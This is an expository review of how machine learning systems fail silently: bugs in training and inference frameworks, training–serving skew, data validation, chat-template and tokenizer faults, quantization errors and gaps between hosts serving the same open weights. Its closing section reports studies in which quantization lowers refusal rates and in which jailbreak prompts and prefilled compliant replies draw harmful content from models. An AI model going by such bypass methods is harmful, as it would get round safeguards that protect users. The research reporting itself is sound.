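Software for training models across many chips has similar bugs. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failures to build the software. The most common causes were API misuse, incorrect implementation, wrong configuration and missing checks. Colossal-AI, for example, ran slowly because the default size of the data bundles that machines exchange was 12 terabytes. Developers changed it to 12 megabytes.

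Nearly half of the repairs (48%) changed no more than ten lines of code. Finding a bug's cause can be much harder than fixing it, partly because some bugs are expensive to reproduce. One user hit an error while training a large model on eight high-end GPUs with a terabyte of main memory, and another user with less hardware could not reproduce it.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) looked at the same three frameworks but excluded problems that developers had solved by changing the framework's code. The remaining 849 problems came mainly from wrong settings, API misuse and incompatible components. The most common remedy, used in 37% of cases, was to fix version and dependency problems. A company that trains models is exposed to these mistakes, mostly made by people who use the frameworks, as well as to the mistakes by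 framework developers that the earlier study mostly describes.

Agent frameworks are software for building assistants that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classified 409 fixed bugs in five of them, including LangChain and AutoGen. General programming faults caused 52% of the bugs, and faults specific to agents caused 22%. Most of the rest were due to documentation and incompatible software. In one agent-specific case, the built-in system prompt for a manager agent called a parameter "request" where the code expected "task", so the agent failed to delegate work. Crashes were again the most common symptom (54%), and 10% of the bugs led to unexpected output.

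A quarter of the bugs were in the layer that connects the framework to models, and 47% of the fixes there included a test. That is only slightly below the 51% for all fixes outside the documentation, though Zhang and colleagues call it disproportionately low.

These studies cannot show how often learned behaviour is to blame, because they were designed to collect software faults. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It classifies 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and attributes 21.4% to errors in APIs and integration, 15.9% to configuration and setup, and 10.0% to "AI logic and behaviour". The last figure is a poor estimate of learned behaviour's share. It includes some faults that are probably conventional, such as misidentifying the user's subscription, and the researchers generally counted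 a model's wrong answer as a bug only if it recurred consistently. They also note that users rarely report wrong answers.

### The test oracle problem

Tests detect crashes easily but can miss a wrong answer that looks like a right one. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer orders sandwiches, chips and cookies for delivery, with a 20% fee and a $5 tip. Google's Gemma 3 model, running in the Transformers library, correctly worked out a total of $29. The same model in vLLM priced each item correctly but then added up the food as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a total of $100, and vLLM reported no error.

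A conventional fault in vLLM lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, by nearly 30%. Some of the model's layers are meant to use the whole text and others only the most recent part, but vLLM limited every layer to the recent part. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found the mistake.

A programmer could not reliably have caught this bug by comparing the answer with one expected string. "The total is $29" and "She pays 29 dollars" are both correct, so an exact comparison would reject good answers. A looser test that only checks for readable text of a reasonable length would accept the incorrect answer of $100. Checking the final number works for arithmetic, but summaries and advice have no such number. Models also make mistakes when the software works correctly, so one wrong answer does not prove there is a bug.

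Developers can get around the last difficulty by asking many questions. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly when everything works. Its score on n randomly chosen questions then has a standard error, a measure of how much it varies by chance, of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points on a test of 100 questions and 0.4 points on a test of 10,000. A bug that lowers accuracy by 2 points could easily go unnoticed on the smaller test but would be clear on the larger one. However, large tests are too slow and expensive to run after every small change.

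Another partial remedy is to look for features that a correct answer should not have. Liu and colleagues examined 102 bugs that produced unexpected text and found five signs: garbled characters (37 bugs), incoherent meaning (20), different answers from setups that should agree (17), abnormal length (15) and repetition (13). They used these signs, along with crashes, to test llama.cpp and found two bugs, which its developers confirmed and fixed. But four of the five signs, covering 85 of the 102 bugs, are visible in the text alone. A fluent answer with a wrong total may show none of those four, in which case only a comparison with another setup's answer would reveal the error.

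### Comparing two engines

If two engines run the same weights on the same input, with deliberate randomness switched off, their output should be nearly identical. A large disagreement suggests that at least one engine is faulty, so testers do not need to know the right answer in advance. About 21% of vLLM's tests compare the results of different implementations or setups, often with Transformers as the reference. Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM may then inherit any mistakes in Transformers.

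A difference in the final text does not show where the calculation went wrong. Gu and colleagues collected 70 resolved silent errors from vLLM and another engine, SGLang. The causes were in the engines' general code (30.6%), the implementation of particular models (25.5%), the kernels (24.5%) and rounding (19.4%). Developers had compared frameworks in about half of these cases, mostly by laborious manual work.

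Gu and colleagues built a tool, EKKA, to automate this work. An AI agent matches the components of the two engines and writes code that puts their intermediate results into the same format. For each component, EKKA then calculates an error ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T and X_R are the outputs of the suspect and reference engines at low precision, and Y_R is the reference output at full precision. The double bars denote the overall size of a difference, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The denominator represents ordinary rounding error. R is close to 1 for a correct component and higher when the suspect engine's error is larger than rounding can explain. Errors carry over into later components, so EKKA looks for the first component after which R stays high. In tests, R was below 1.5 for at least 99% of correct components and between 3.13 and about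 1,094 for faulty ones.

On 17 real bugs, EKKA listed the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts, and its success rate rose to 88% with five attempts. Diagnosing a bug cost about $30 on average. EKKA also found the causes of four bugs that were still unresolved, and developers confirmed all four.

This is good evidence that engineers can trace many silent failures efficiently, but someone first has to suspect a bug and find an input that reproduces it. Gu and colleagues could use only 12 of the 36 relevant bugs in their original collection, mostly because they lacked suitable hardware, and they added five later ones. EKKA also needs a correct reference, and R stays near 1 if both engines contain the same mistake. EKKA is poorly suited to faulty chips and to bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests.

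### How far the counts apply to AI services

Developers may fix a bug before it harms anyone, so a collection of bugs is not a collection of incidents. Like operators' records, these collections give every entry equal weight and probably underrepresent silent failures.

Private serving stacks may have a different mix of faults. A company that chooses its own chips and software versions should have fewer of the environment faults that make up 29% of causes in the engine study. It can also buy hardware for tests that volunteers cannot run. But fewer people can inspect its code, and outsiders cannot run its models on a second engine if the weights are secret. Liu and colleagues report that Hugging Face uses the open engine vLLM and that Microsoft has built another, DeepSpeed, into its infrastructure, so bugs in open engines can also affect companies' customers.

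## Engineers' accounts of fragile data pipelines

Most of the bugs in public collections are in code. A machine learning system can also break while its code stays the same, for instance when a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres or a table stops updating. Companies keep such data private, so the evidence comes mainly from engineers who describe systems they have run. Most of these are recommendation and advertising systems, which predict what a person will click, install or buy. Features are the inputs to such a model, and labels are the outcomes it should predict.

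### Technical debt in machine learning

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992. A shortcut in software saves time now but makes later changes harder, much as a loan accrues interest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and eight other Google engineers, applies the idea to machine learning. It argues that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from their dependence on data.

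Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. These figures are a rough illustration, not a measurement. For example, a courier firm might use a ready-made package to predict delivery times. Its programmers would write code to convert addresses, orders and traffic reports into the package's format and to convert the predictions back. Each conversion could contain a mistake, and the firm would have to redo most of them to try a different package.

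The inputs to a model are also entangled, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the courier firm predicts delivery times from the distance and the number of traffic lights. Each kilometre takes 3 minutes, each light adds 1 minute, and the city has about two lights per kilometre. If the firm loses its data on lights and retrains the model, the weight on distance rises from 3 to about 5, because it now includes the delay from the lights. City predictions remain accurate, but the model now predicts about 50 minutes for a 10-kilometre motorway trip without lights, which actually takes 30.

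Other systems may depend on a model without its owners' knowledge. The courier firm might save its model's predictions in a shared log, where the payroll team finds them and starts using them to set drivers' pay. Making the predictions more accurate would then change that pay. Sculley and colleagues call such systems undeclared consumers and recommend restricting access to a model's output.

The model's inputs can be unstable too, especially if another team controls them. If a map service overstates every distance by 10%, training compensates with a smaller weight on distance. When the map team corrects the error, the courier's predictions become 9% too short. A firm can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the map data until it has tested the new version, but the copy gradually goes out of date.

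Finally, these systems need a lot of configuration, and engineers often treat it as an afterthought. In one of the paper's examples, software logged a feature incorrectly from 14 to 17 September. Another feature has no data before 7 October, and a third is unavailable in the live service, so the service needs a substitute. Anyone who trains a model on September's data has to leave out those four days, and training will probably still run without crashing if they forget.

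Sculley and colleagues make a convincing case that these problems can happen, and the mechanisms are simple enough to check with arithmetic. Their paper is much weaker evidence of how often the problems happen, because it has no incident counts and no comparison with other kinds of software. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric and add that a team's ability to move quickly does not prove its debt is low. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to refute, since a healthy system could have debt that has not shown up yet.

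### How training–serving skew arises

Training–serving skew can arise, for example, on a shopping website that uses how long a visitor has been on the site to predict whether they will buy something.

1. The website records when visitors arrive, what they do and whether they buy.
2. Overnight, a program reads these records, calculates how many minutes each visitor stayed and attaches the outcome.
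3. Training uses this table to set the model's weights.
4. Engineers copy the finished model to the live website.
5. When a new visitor arrives, a second program calculates the time on site within a fraction of a second, and the model turns it into a prediction.

The programs in steps 2 and 5 are supposed to calculate the same thing, but they often share no code. The overnight program can process a whole table at once, while the live one has to handle each request as it arrives. Sometimes different teams write them in different languages.

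Suppose training produces this model, where t is the time in minutes and p is the probability of a purchase:

z = −3 + 0.5t

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the live program supplies t in seconds, it passes on 240 instead of 4 after four minutes on the site, and z becomes 117 instead of −1.

| Time on site | Correct prediction (minutes) | Faulty prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 88% |
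| 1 minute | 8% | over 99.99% |
| 4 minutes | 27% | over 99.99% |
| 8 minutes | 73% | over 99.99% |

If the website treats anyone with a probability above 50% as a likely buyer, the cut-off should be six minutes. Imagine 1,000 visitors, of whom 900 leave before then and 90 of those buy something. Of the 100 who stay longer, 70 buy. The correct system classifies 810 + 70 = 880 visitors correctly, or 88%. The faulty system has the same weights and runs without crashing, but its cut-off is six seconds. If everyone stays longer than that, it predicts 1,000 purchases and is correct for only 160 visitors, or 16%.

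AUC, a popular measure of model quality, would not reveal this fault. It is the probability that a randomly chosen buyer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer. Multiplying every visitor's time by 60 doesn't change the order of the visitors, so an AUC calculated from z stays the same. In a model with several features, though, the faulty one would outweigh the others and probably change the order.

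Some engineers use the term more broadly. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide based on experience at Google, also counts changes in the world between training and use, such as a shift in customers' tastes. Zinkevich's simple test for telling such changes from conventional faults is to run the model on the same example in the training and live systems. The results should be identical, and a difference probably means an engineering error. Like a comparison of two inference engines, this test doesn't require knowing the right answer.

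When LinkedIn's engineers rebuilt the software that ranks posts in its feed, they recalculated the scores of past sessions offline and compared them with the live scores. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that they found "numerous" bugs in the live system this way, and that fixing these narrowed the gap between the two sets of scores.

### Errors that data can hide

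A unit error of this size would soon become obvious on a busy website, but many data errors produce believable output. Missing values are a common source of such errors. Some kinds of model cannot handle them, so programmers fill the gaps with a default value. Amazon's *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a badly chosen default can shift the predictions. If the shopping website's time feature disappeared and the software filled in zero, the model would give every visitor a 5% chance of buying, which looks reasonable. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a feature during the transition. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and a model that still depends on them suddenly gets worse.

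Data can also change format. A schema describes what a dataset should contain, including its columns and their types. If a product category appears as "boardGames" in training and "boardgames" in the live data, nothing crashes because both are valid text, but the model has no weight for the second spelling and may treat it as an unknown category.

A table that stops updating causes a more gradual decline. Zinkevich reports that the Google Play app store once had a table that was six months out of date, and that just refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He says such a refresh sometimes helps more than any other launch that quarter.

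Rows can disappear when software joins two tables by matching their entries on something like a customer number. A common type of join discards entries without a match. If a shop joins its orders to a list of loyalty-card holders this way, orders from all other customers are missing from the training data. Filters can have the same effect. Zinkevich gives an example from Google Plus, a former social network. The pipeline for its page of trending posts deliberately dropped older posts. Engineers copied that pipeline for the main stream, where older posts still mattered, and the copy dropped them too.

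Leakage from the future is the opposite problem, in which the training data contain too much. Suppose a shop wants to predict which orders customers will return, and its training table includes the refund date. The model will do very well in tests but be useless in practice, because a new order has no refund date. Baylor, Breck and colleagues warn in *TFX* (2017), a paper on Google's machine learning platform, that a model with this fault can pass validation. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls leakage "the most pernicious form of skew".

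Leakage is hard to prevent because records often arrive late. If someone watches a video at 12:00 and a network delay holds up the record until 12:10, a prediction made at 12:05 could not have used it. Engineers who later rebuild the training data by selecting every record with a time before 12:05 will include it by mistake. *USDB* (2026), on a storage system at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, therefore recommends tracking which records the live system had actually received.

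### Checking data before a model uses them

Google's platform checks data much as programmers test code. According to Baylor and colleagues, it calculates statistics for each dataset, such as how often each feature is present and how its values are distributed. It then compares these with a schema that engineers maintain. The schema can specify a feature's type, the minimum share of examples that must contain it, and the range or list of values it may take. A list of allowed categories would catch "boardgames", and a minimum share would catch the missing time feature, if the check runs before the software fills in defaults.

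Some violations come from valid data. A shop may have started selling a new category, for example, so the schema is out of date. Google's platform therefore also proposes a schema change for each anomaly, and an engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong.

A schema check can miss a value that is possible but wrong. A time of 20 could be in minutes or seconds. Comparing the live data with the training data is more informative, because a median of 2 in training and 120 in use is a strong hint that someone has confused the units. For a feature with categories, a simple measure is the largest difference in any category's share:

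d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of category i in the training data and qᵢ is its share in the live data. If phones rise from 60% of the training data to 85% of the live data, computers fall from 30% to 5%, and tablets stay at 10%, then d is 0.25. Engineers can set an alarm for when d exceeds a chosen threshold.

Google Play engineers found a serious case of skew by comparing the live service's logs with training data from the same day. A few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs. In an A/B test, which gave some users the fixed version and others the old one, the fix increased the rate of app installs from the store's main page by 2%. This is some of the best evidence in this literature because the test had a comparison group and measured what users did.

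The 2% increase matches the one Zinkevich reports for the stale table in Google Play. The descriptions differ enough that they probably refer to separate faults, but Zinkevich also co-wrote the TFX paper, so the two results may not be independent. Engineers are also more likely to publish a fix that worked well, so this figure is weak evidence of the typical benefit. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues conclude more generally that errors in the input can cancel out any gains from better algorithms, and that companies should therefore take data as seriously as algorithms.

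False alarms are the main drawback of these checks. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) point out that a system may have thousands of features, and that in a very large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 1,000 healthy features and a test that wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time, engineers would get about 50 false alarms per round of checks. Baylor and colleagues found that users tend to turn the checks off when this happens.

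Monitoring accuracy directly would be better, but the correct answers often arrive late or never. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest estimating accuracy from the mix of live cases. In their example, a model predicts whether New York taxi passengers will tip more than 20%. During training, it was right for 80% of rides in the Financial District and 50% in Midtown. With 100 live rides in the Financial District and 500 in Midtown, the estimated accuracy is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) / 600 = 55%. This method helps when the mix of rides changes, but it assumes that accuracy within each area stays the same. A bug that corrupted the fares would change accuracy within each area, but the estimate would stay at 55%.

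Sculley and colleagues recommend a cruder check that compares the average prediction with what actually happens. On the shopping website, predictions of nearly 100% against an actual purchase rate of 16% would reveal the unit error.

### Preventing skew, and what it costs

Engineers can avoid much of this trouble by saving the features that the live system used and training on those. Zinkevich reports that YouTube's home page improved significantly after it switched to this method, though he gives no figure. Engineers can also package the code that calculates features with the model, as Google's platform does, so that training and serving run the same code.

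Saving every input to every prediction is expensive. A video service may use thousands of a person's past actions for each prediction, and it would have to store nearly the same history every time. *Versioned Late Materialization* describes this duplication as a bottleneck. ByteDance's solution is to save only the most recent actions and some timestamps, and reconstruct the rest later. New features are also difficult because the live system has not yet saved any values for them. Even a correct pipeline can supply old values if its updates lag behind events, as *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out.

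These costs help explain why skew persists at companies that understand it well. The food delivery company DoorDash uses a model to predict whether people who see a restaurant's advertisement will place an order. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace*, report that the model's AUC was 4.3% lower in live use than in offline tests. They attributed almost all of the gap to differences in how software generated the features. The gap had grown as the team added features, which the debt argument would predict.

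ByteDance's engineers say they "frequently" see models improve in offline tests and then do worse with real users, but they don't say how often. They describe inconsistent user histories as a primary cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with practitioners in several fields for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, but they studied what information teams collect, not how often their systems fail.

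Nobody has published a good estimate of how common these errors are. The engineers at Google, LinkedIn, DoorDash and ByteDance know their systems well, and their accounts agree on the mechanisms. But they all work on large recommendation or advertising systems whose features change constantly, and several were describing a problem that their own new software was meant to solve. A hospital that updates its model once a year could have different problems. Operators' outage counts would miss most of these errors, because a model with skewed inputs usually keeps producing output.

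### Prompts and retrieval instead of features

Applications built on language models often have no traditional machine-learning features. Their developers write prompts, and many applications also use a retrieval index, a store of documents that software searches for passages relevant to a question. Much of the debt argument still seems to apply. A prompt may stop working if the provider replaces the underlying model. If nobody rebuilds the index after a company changes its refund policy, the assistant will quote the old policy, just as a recommender would use a stale table.

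Researchers have tried to measure this debt by counting comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 open-source projects that use language models with 159 older machine learning projects and 159 projects without machine learning. An automatic classifier labelled 3.95% of comments as admissions in the language model projects, 4.10% in the older machine learning projects and 3.23% in the projects without machine learning. The gap between machine learning projects and other software now looks much smaller than in an earlier study, which found about twice as much admitted debt in machine learning projects.

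Even the remaining difference may not be real. When the researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from the language-model projects, they found that 44% were not admissions of debt. Removing that share would reduce those projects' rate from 3.95% to about 2.2%. The researchers did not report the same check for the other groups. If only 32% of the flagged comments in the non-machine-learning projects were flagged wrongly, the two rates would be equal. The language-model projects are also younger, and a comment about a shortcut does not show that the software failed. The study is therefore weak evidence that these applications carry more debt than other software.

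Prompts appear to be a new source of debt. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) classified 998 admissions of debt by hand, using a collection of 93,142 Python files from January 2024. Prompts accounted for 66 of them (6.6%), more than any other category specific to language models. One programmer had written "TODO: refine the prompt template". Together, the categories specific to language models made up only 18% of the admissions. Neither study has a category for retrieval indexes.

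Comments record only the debt that programmers have noticed. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most prompt debt is silent, because many prompts have no owner, specification or tests, and nobody can tell when a change makes them worse. That is plausible and would mean the counts are too low, but comments can't be used to test it. One possible test is to run the same prompts before and after a change of model.

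*Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes software that turns users' past behaviour into prompts for search, advertising and recommendations. If training and serving retrieve different histories for the same person, the prompts differ. The engineers applied the established remedy of saving the data used in live requests and building the training prompts from it. They report that more than 99% of features now match between training and serving.

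## The same model run on different software: templates, tokenizers and quantization

A problem similar to training–serving skew affects language models whose weights are public. OpenAI, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and others publish the weights of some models. Anyone may run these models, but with software slightly different from what the developer used to train them. Many customers rent access from a hosting company because large models need so much hardware. Moonshot's guide for its Kimi K2 model gives 16 GPUs as the smallest setup for long texts, according to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Hosts differ in quantization, safety filters and the length of text they accept, so *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service a customer gets.

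### From a conversation to a string

The chat template turns a whole conversation into one long string. Suppose someone asks OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b whether a museum is open, gets an answer and asks a follow-up question. Developers have posted output from the model's template on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. In that format, with capitalised words in place of the special markers, the string for the next reply is:

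> START user TEXT Is the museum open today? END START assistant CHANNEL final TEXT Yes, until six. END START user TEXT And on Sunday? END START assistant

Each capitalised word stands for one token with no other use. The channel label "final" separates text for the user from the model's reasoning. The string stops right after the last "assistant", so the most likely continuation is an answer. A complete string would begin with a block of instructions that includes the date and a line such as "Reasoning: high".

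Small slips in this string cause no error message, but they change what the model receives.

| Fault | Part that changes | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled start marker | START START user TEXT And on Sunday? END | A message that seems to begin twice, which training probably never contained |
| Missing end marker | TEXT And on Sunday? START assistant | A question that never ends, with the reply opening inside it |
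| Wrong role label | START user TEXT Yes, until six. END | The model's own earlier answer as a claim by the user |

A doubled start marker may do little harm, because the rest of the string is intact, but only a test can confirm that. A wrong label can affect safety. For example, if the software labelled the user's text "system", any user could give instructions with the operator's authority.

### Three mismatches that disabled Kimi K2's tools

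Templates also cover tool calls, the structured requests with which a model asks the surrounding software to run a search, for example. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. In one run, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 tool calls, all in a valid format. When an engineer ran the published weights on vLLM, only 218 valid calls came back. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three faults:

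1. The string stopped after the user's message, without the marker and label that open the model's turn. Moonshot's template code could add them on request, but it didn't list that option explicitly, and vLLM passes on only listed options for security reasons. The model often just continued the conversation in plain text.
2. Some earlier messages were empty. vLLM turned each of these into a list containing an empty text, and the template, which expected plain text, copied the list's brackets and quotation marks into the string.
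3. The code that reads tool calls was too strict. Kimi K2 should write "functions.search:2" but sometimes wrote "search:2", especially if the conversation already contained names in that form. vLLM then discarded a call that was otherwise usable. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old calls before the model receives them.

The engineer narrowed down the first fault by building the string separately and sending it to a part of vLLM that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM used the template. It's hard to blame either side alone, because each followed its own rules and the rules were incompatible. Moonshot updated its files, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM.

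After the fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid (the account also gives the number as 971). Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools the request had not offered. vLLM describes this as hallucination, which makes it learned behaviour. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer. The service's perfect score is therefore partly due to a safeguard that does not come with the weights.

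### Corrections to gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its own materials were inconsistent. Developers on Hugging Face compared the template, OpenAI's software library for the format and its written guide, and found that a settings file omitted the marker that ends a tool call from the list of tokens at which the engine should stop. The model kept generating text after the call and, as one developer put it, "kind of goes off the rails". The template also treated any text before a tool call as private reasoning, although the model sometimes outputs a plan meant for the user at that point.

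Another developer reported that the template ended previous answers with the wrong marker. An OpenAI employee replied that the official guide was wrong and proposed a correction. An engineer who had followed the guide exactly would have built faulty strings.

Agents had trouble with the format too. Mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source harness for coding tasks, uses a more common message format than gpt-oss's native one. In *ReCUBE* (2026), a test of code generation, gpt-oss-20b made about 25 format errors per task in this harness. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) adapted the harness to write the native format and added the tools that the model seemed to have been trained to use. gpt-oss-20b then solved 60.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b has a published score of 62.4% but scored only 26%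 on a public leaderboard that uses a generic harness. The leaderboard's logs show that it called one undefined editing tool 860 times.

Mavrin changed the format and the tools together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence that the published score was real and that little can be inferred about the weights from a poor result in another harness.

Using a model's native chat template can lower its accuracy on a particular task, so the template's effect has to be measured. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions each, with and without the chat template, keeping the content of the prompt the same. All six were less accurate with the template.

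### Token numbers and rounded weights

The tokenizer can convert a correct string into the wrong numbers. It has to recognise each special marker as one token. If it splits a marker into ordinary characters, the string still looks normal to a programmer, but the model does not receive the signal it learned in training. If the tokenizer comes from the wrong model version, one extra entry near the start of the vocabulary may raise every later token's number by one, so the model receives the neighbouring token instead of the intended one. vLLM's account therefore recommends inspecting the token numbers when a problem is hard to find.

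Quantization changes the weights themselves. With 4 bits, software can store only 16 different values, so it usually divides the weights into small groups and chooses the 16 values separately for each one. Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.80 to 0.70. Sixteen evenly spaced values have 15 gaps, so the step between them is 1.50 / 15 = 0.10. A weight of 0.44 becomes

−0.80 + 12 × 0.10 = 0.40

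The software stores 12 for this weight and stores the starting point and step once for the whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 6.70, the step would be 0.50 and 0.44 would become 0.20. One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its group much less precise.

A correct implementation of this method is never off by more than half a step, and storing 0.44 as 0.40 is an expected effect of making the model smaller. But a conventional software fault could make the engine read the stored 12 with a step of 0.20 from another group, giving −0.80 + 12 × 0.20 = 1.60.

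Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, came across a clear example. Kaya made 4-bit versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with two popular methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values, AWQ and GPTQ, and measured how much probability each version gave to replies from the original. The average probability per token fell by a factor of about 1.08 with AWQ (the logarithm fell by 0.080) and about 11,000 with GPTQ (9.335). Storing some layers at 6 bits made no difference, and GPTQ worked well on another model, so the fault lay in this particular conversion, not the precision. Smaller drops are harder to classify, because a loss of two points on a test could come from ordinary rounding or from a bug that affects a few layers.

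### Comparisons between hosts

Moonshot's test reports two numbers for each host. One is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The other, F1, measures whether the host calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service:

F1 = 2B / (H + M)

H and M are the numbers of requests on which the host and Moonshot's service call a tool, and B is the number on which both do. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, because even an unchanged service varies from run to run. Moonshot therefore treats anything above 80% as acceptable for this version of Kimi K2. These are some results from 15 November 2025:

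| Service | Tool calls | Valid format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Groq's calls were all well formed, but Groq often called tools on different requests from Moonshot. By the formula, there were only about 485 requests on which Nebius and Moonshot both called a tool. At Together and three other hosts, 72–73% of calls were valid, close to the results for the plain engines vLLM and SGLang. The most likely explanation is that these hosts ran such an engine without an equivalent of the Enforcer, though the test can't confirm this.

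Moonshot has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) uses the benchmark to promote the company's own service. But Moonshot has published the test code and half of the requests, so a host can check its own score.

Independent tests of gpt-oss-120b also found large gaps between hosts. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the model through the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% for six hosts, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score. Azure had a conventional software fault. It ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested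 level of reasoning and always used "medium". Microsoft identified the fault, and Azure's median rose to 93.3% after the repair, which is strong evidence that the fault caused the low score.

Artificial Analysis (2026) later began to compare hosts with a reference that it runs itself, following the developer's instructions. The comparison covers tool calling, hard academic questions and long documents. In August 2026, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference. With GLM-5.2, strict limits on output length cut answers off before the reasoning was finished, and the most restrictive hosts scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

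In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts. Ten scored at least 97% of the reference. Google Vertex was lowest at 78%, followed by Together at 81%. Amazon Bedrock, one of the weaker hosts in the 2025 test, scored 104%. Hosts can score above the reference, and a score slightly above it may be chance.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

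These comparisons start from the same published weights, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from something the host did, including any quantization. They seldom show which layer is responsible, and Wu and colleagues point out that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. A host might have used a different engine, reduced the precision without saying so, or substituted a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, found that price did not predict accuracy and that a service can pass a test of the model's identity and still give worse answers. Wrong settings, shortened inputs and hidden changes to the prompt could all cause this.

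An average can also hide a fault on a few machines. If 2% of requests reach a faulty machine, a single question will usually be fine, but a task with 50 requests has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of reaching one. Wu and colleagues looked for occasional large deviations on seven routes to DeepSeek models. The deviations had little relation to accuracy on science questions, but on routes where they were pronounced, success on long command-line tasks fell as the tasks used the model more. Seven routes are too few to establish the cause, and time limits or tool errors could also have contributed.

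None of these studies measured harm to users. A programmer whose tool calls fail will probably notice and switch hosts, but nobody knows how many people relied on Azure's answers before the fix.

### Safety tests on a different stack

Developers normally test a model's safety on their own software stack. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that some companies would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. But differences between stacks can also affect whether the model itself refuses a request.

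*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of six small models and various storage formats. In nine of them, a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. The largest fall was in a GPTQ version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, although its quality score rose by 8 points. A company that checks only quality could therefore approve a version that refuses far fewer harmful requests. With Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, the refusal rate never changed by more than 3 points.

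Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% and a 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its judgement had not improved. In a different test, however, where Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original, in 24.2% of cases compared with 18.0%.

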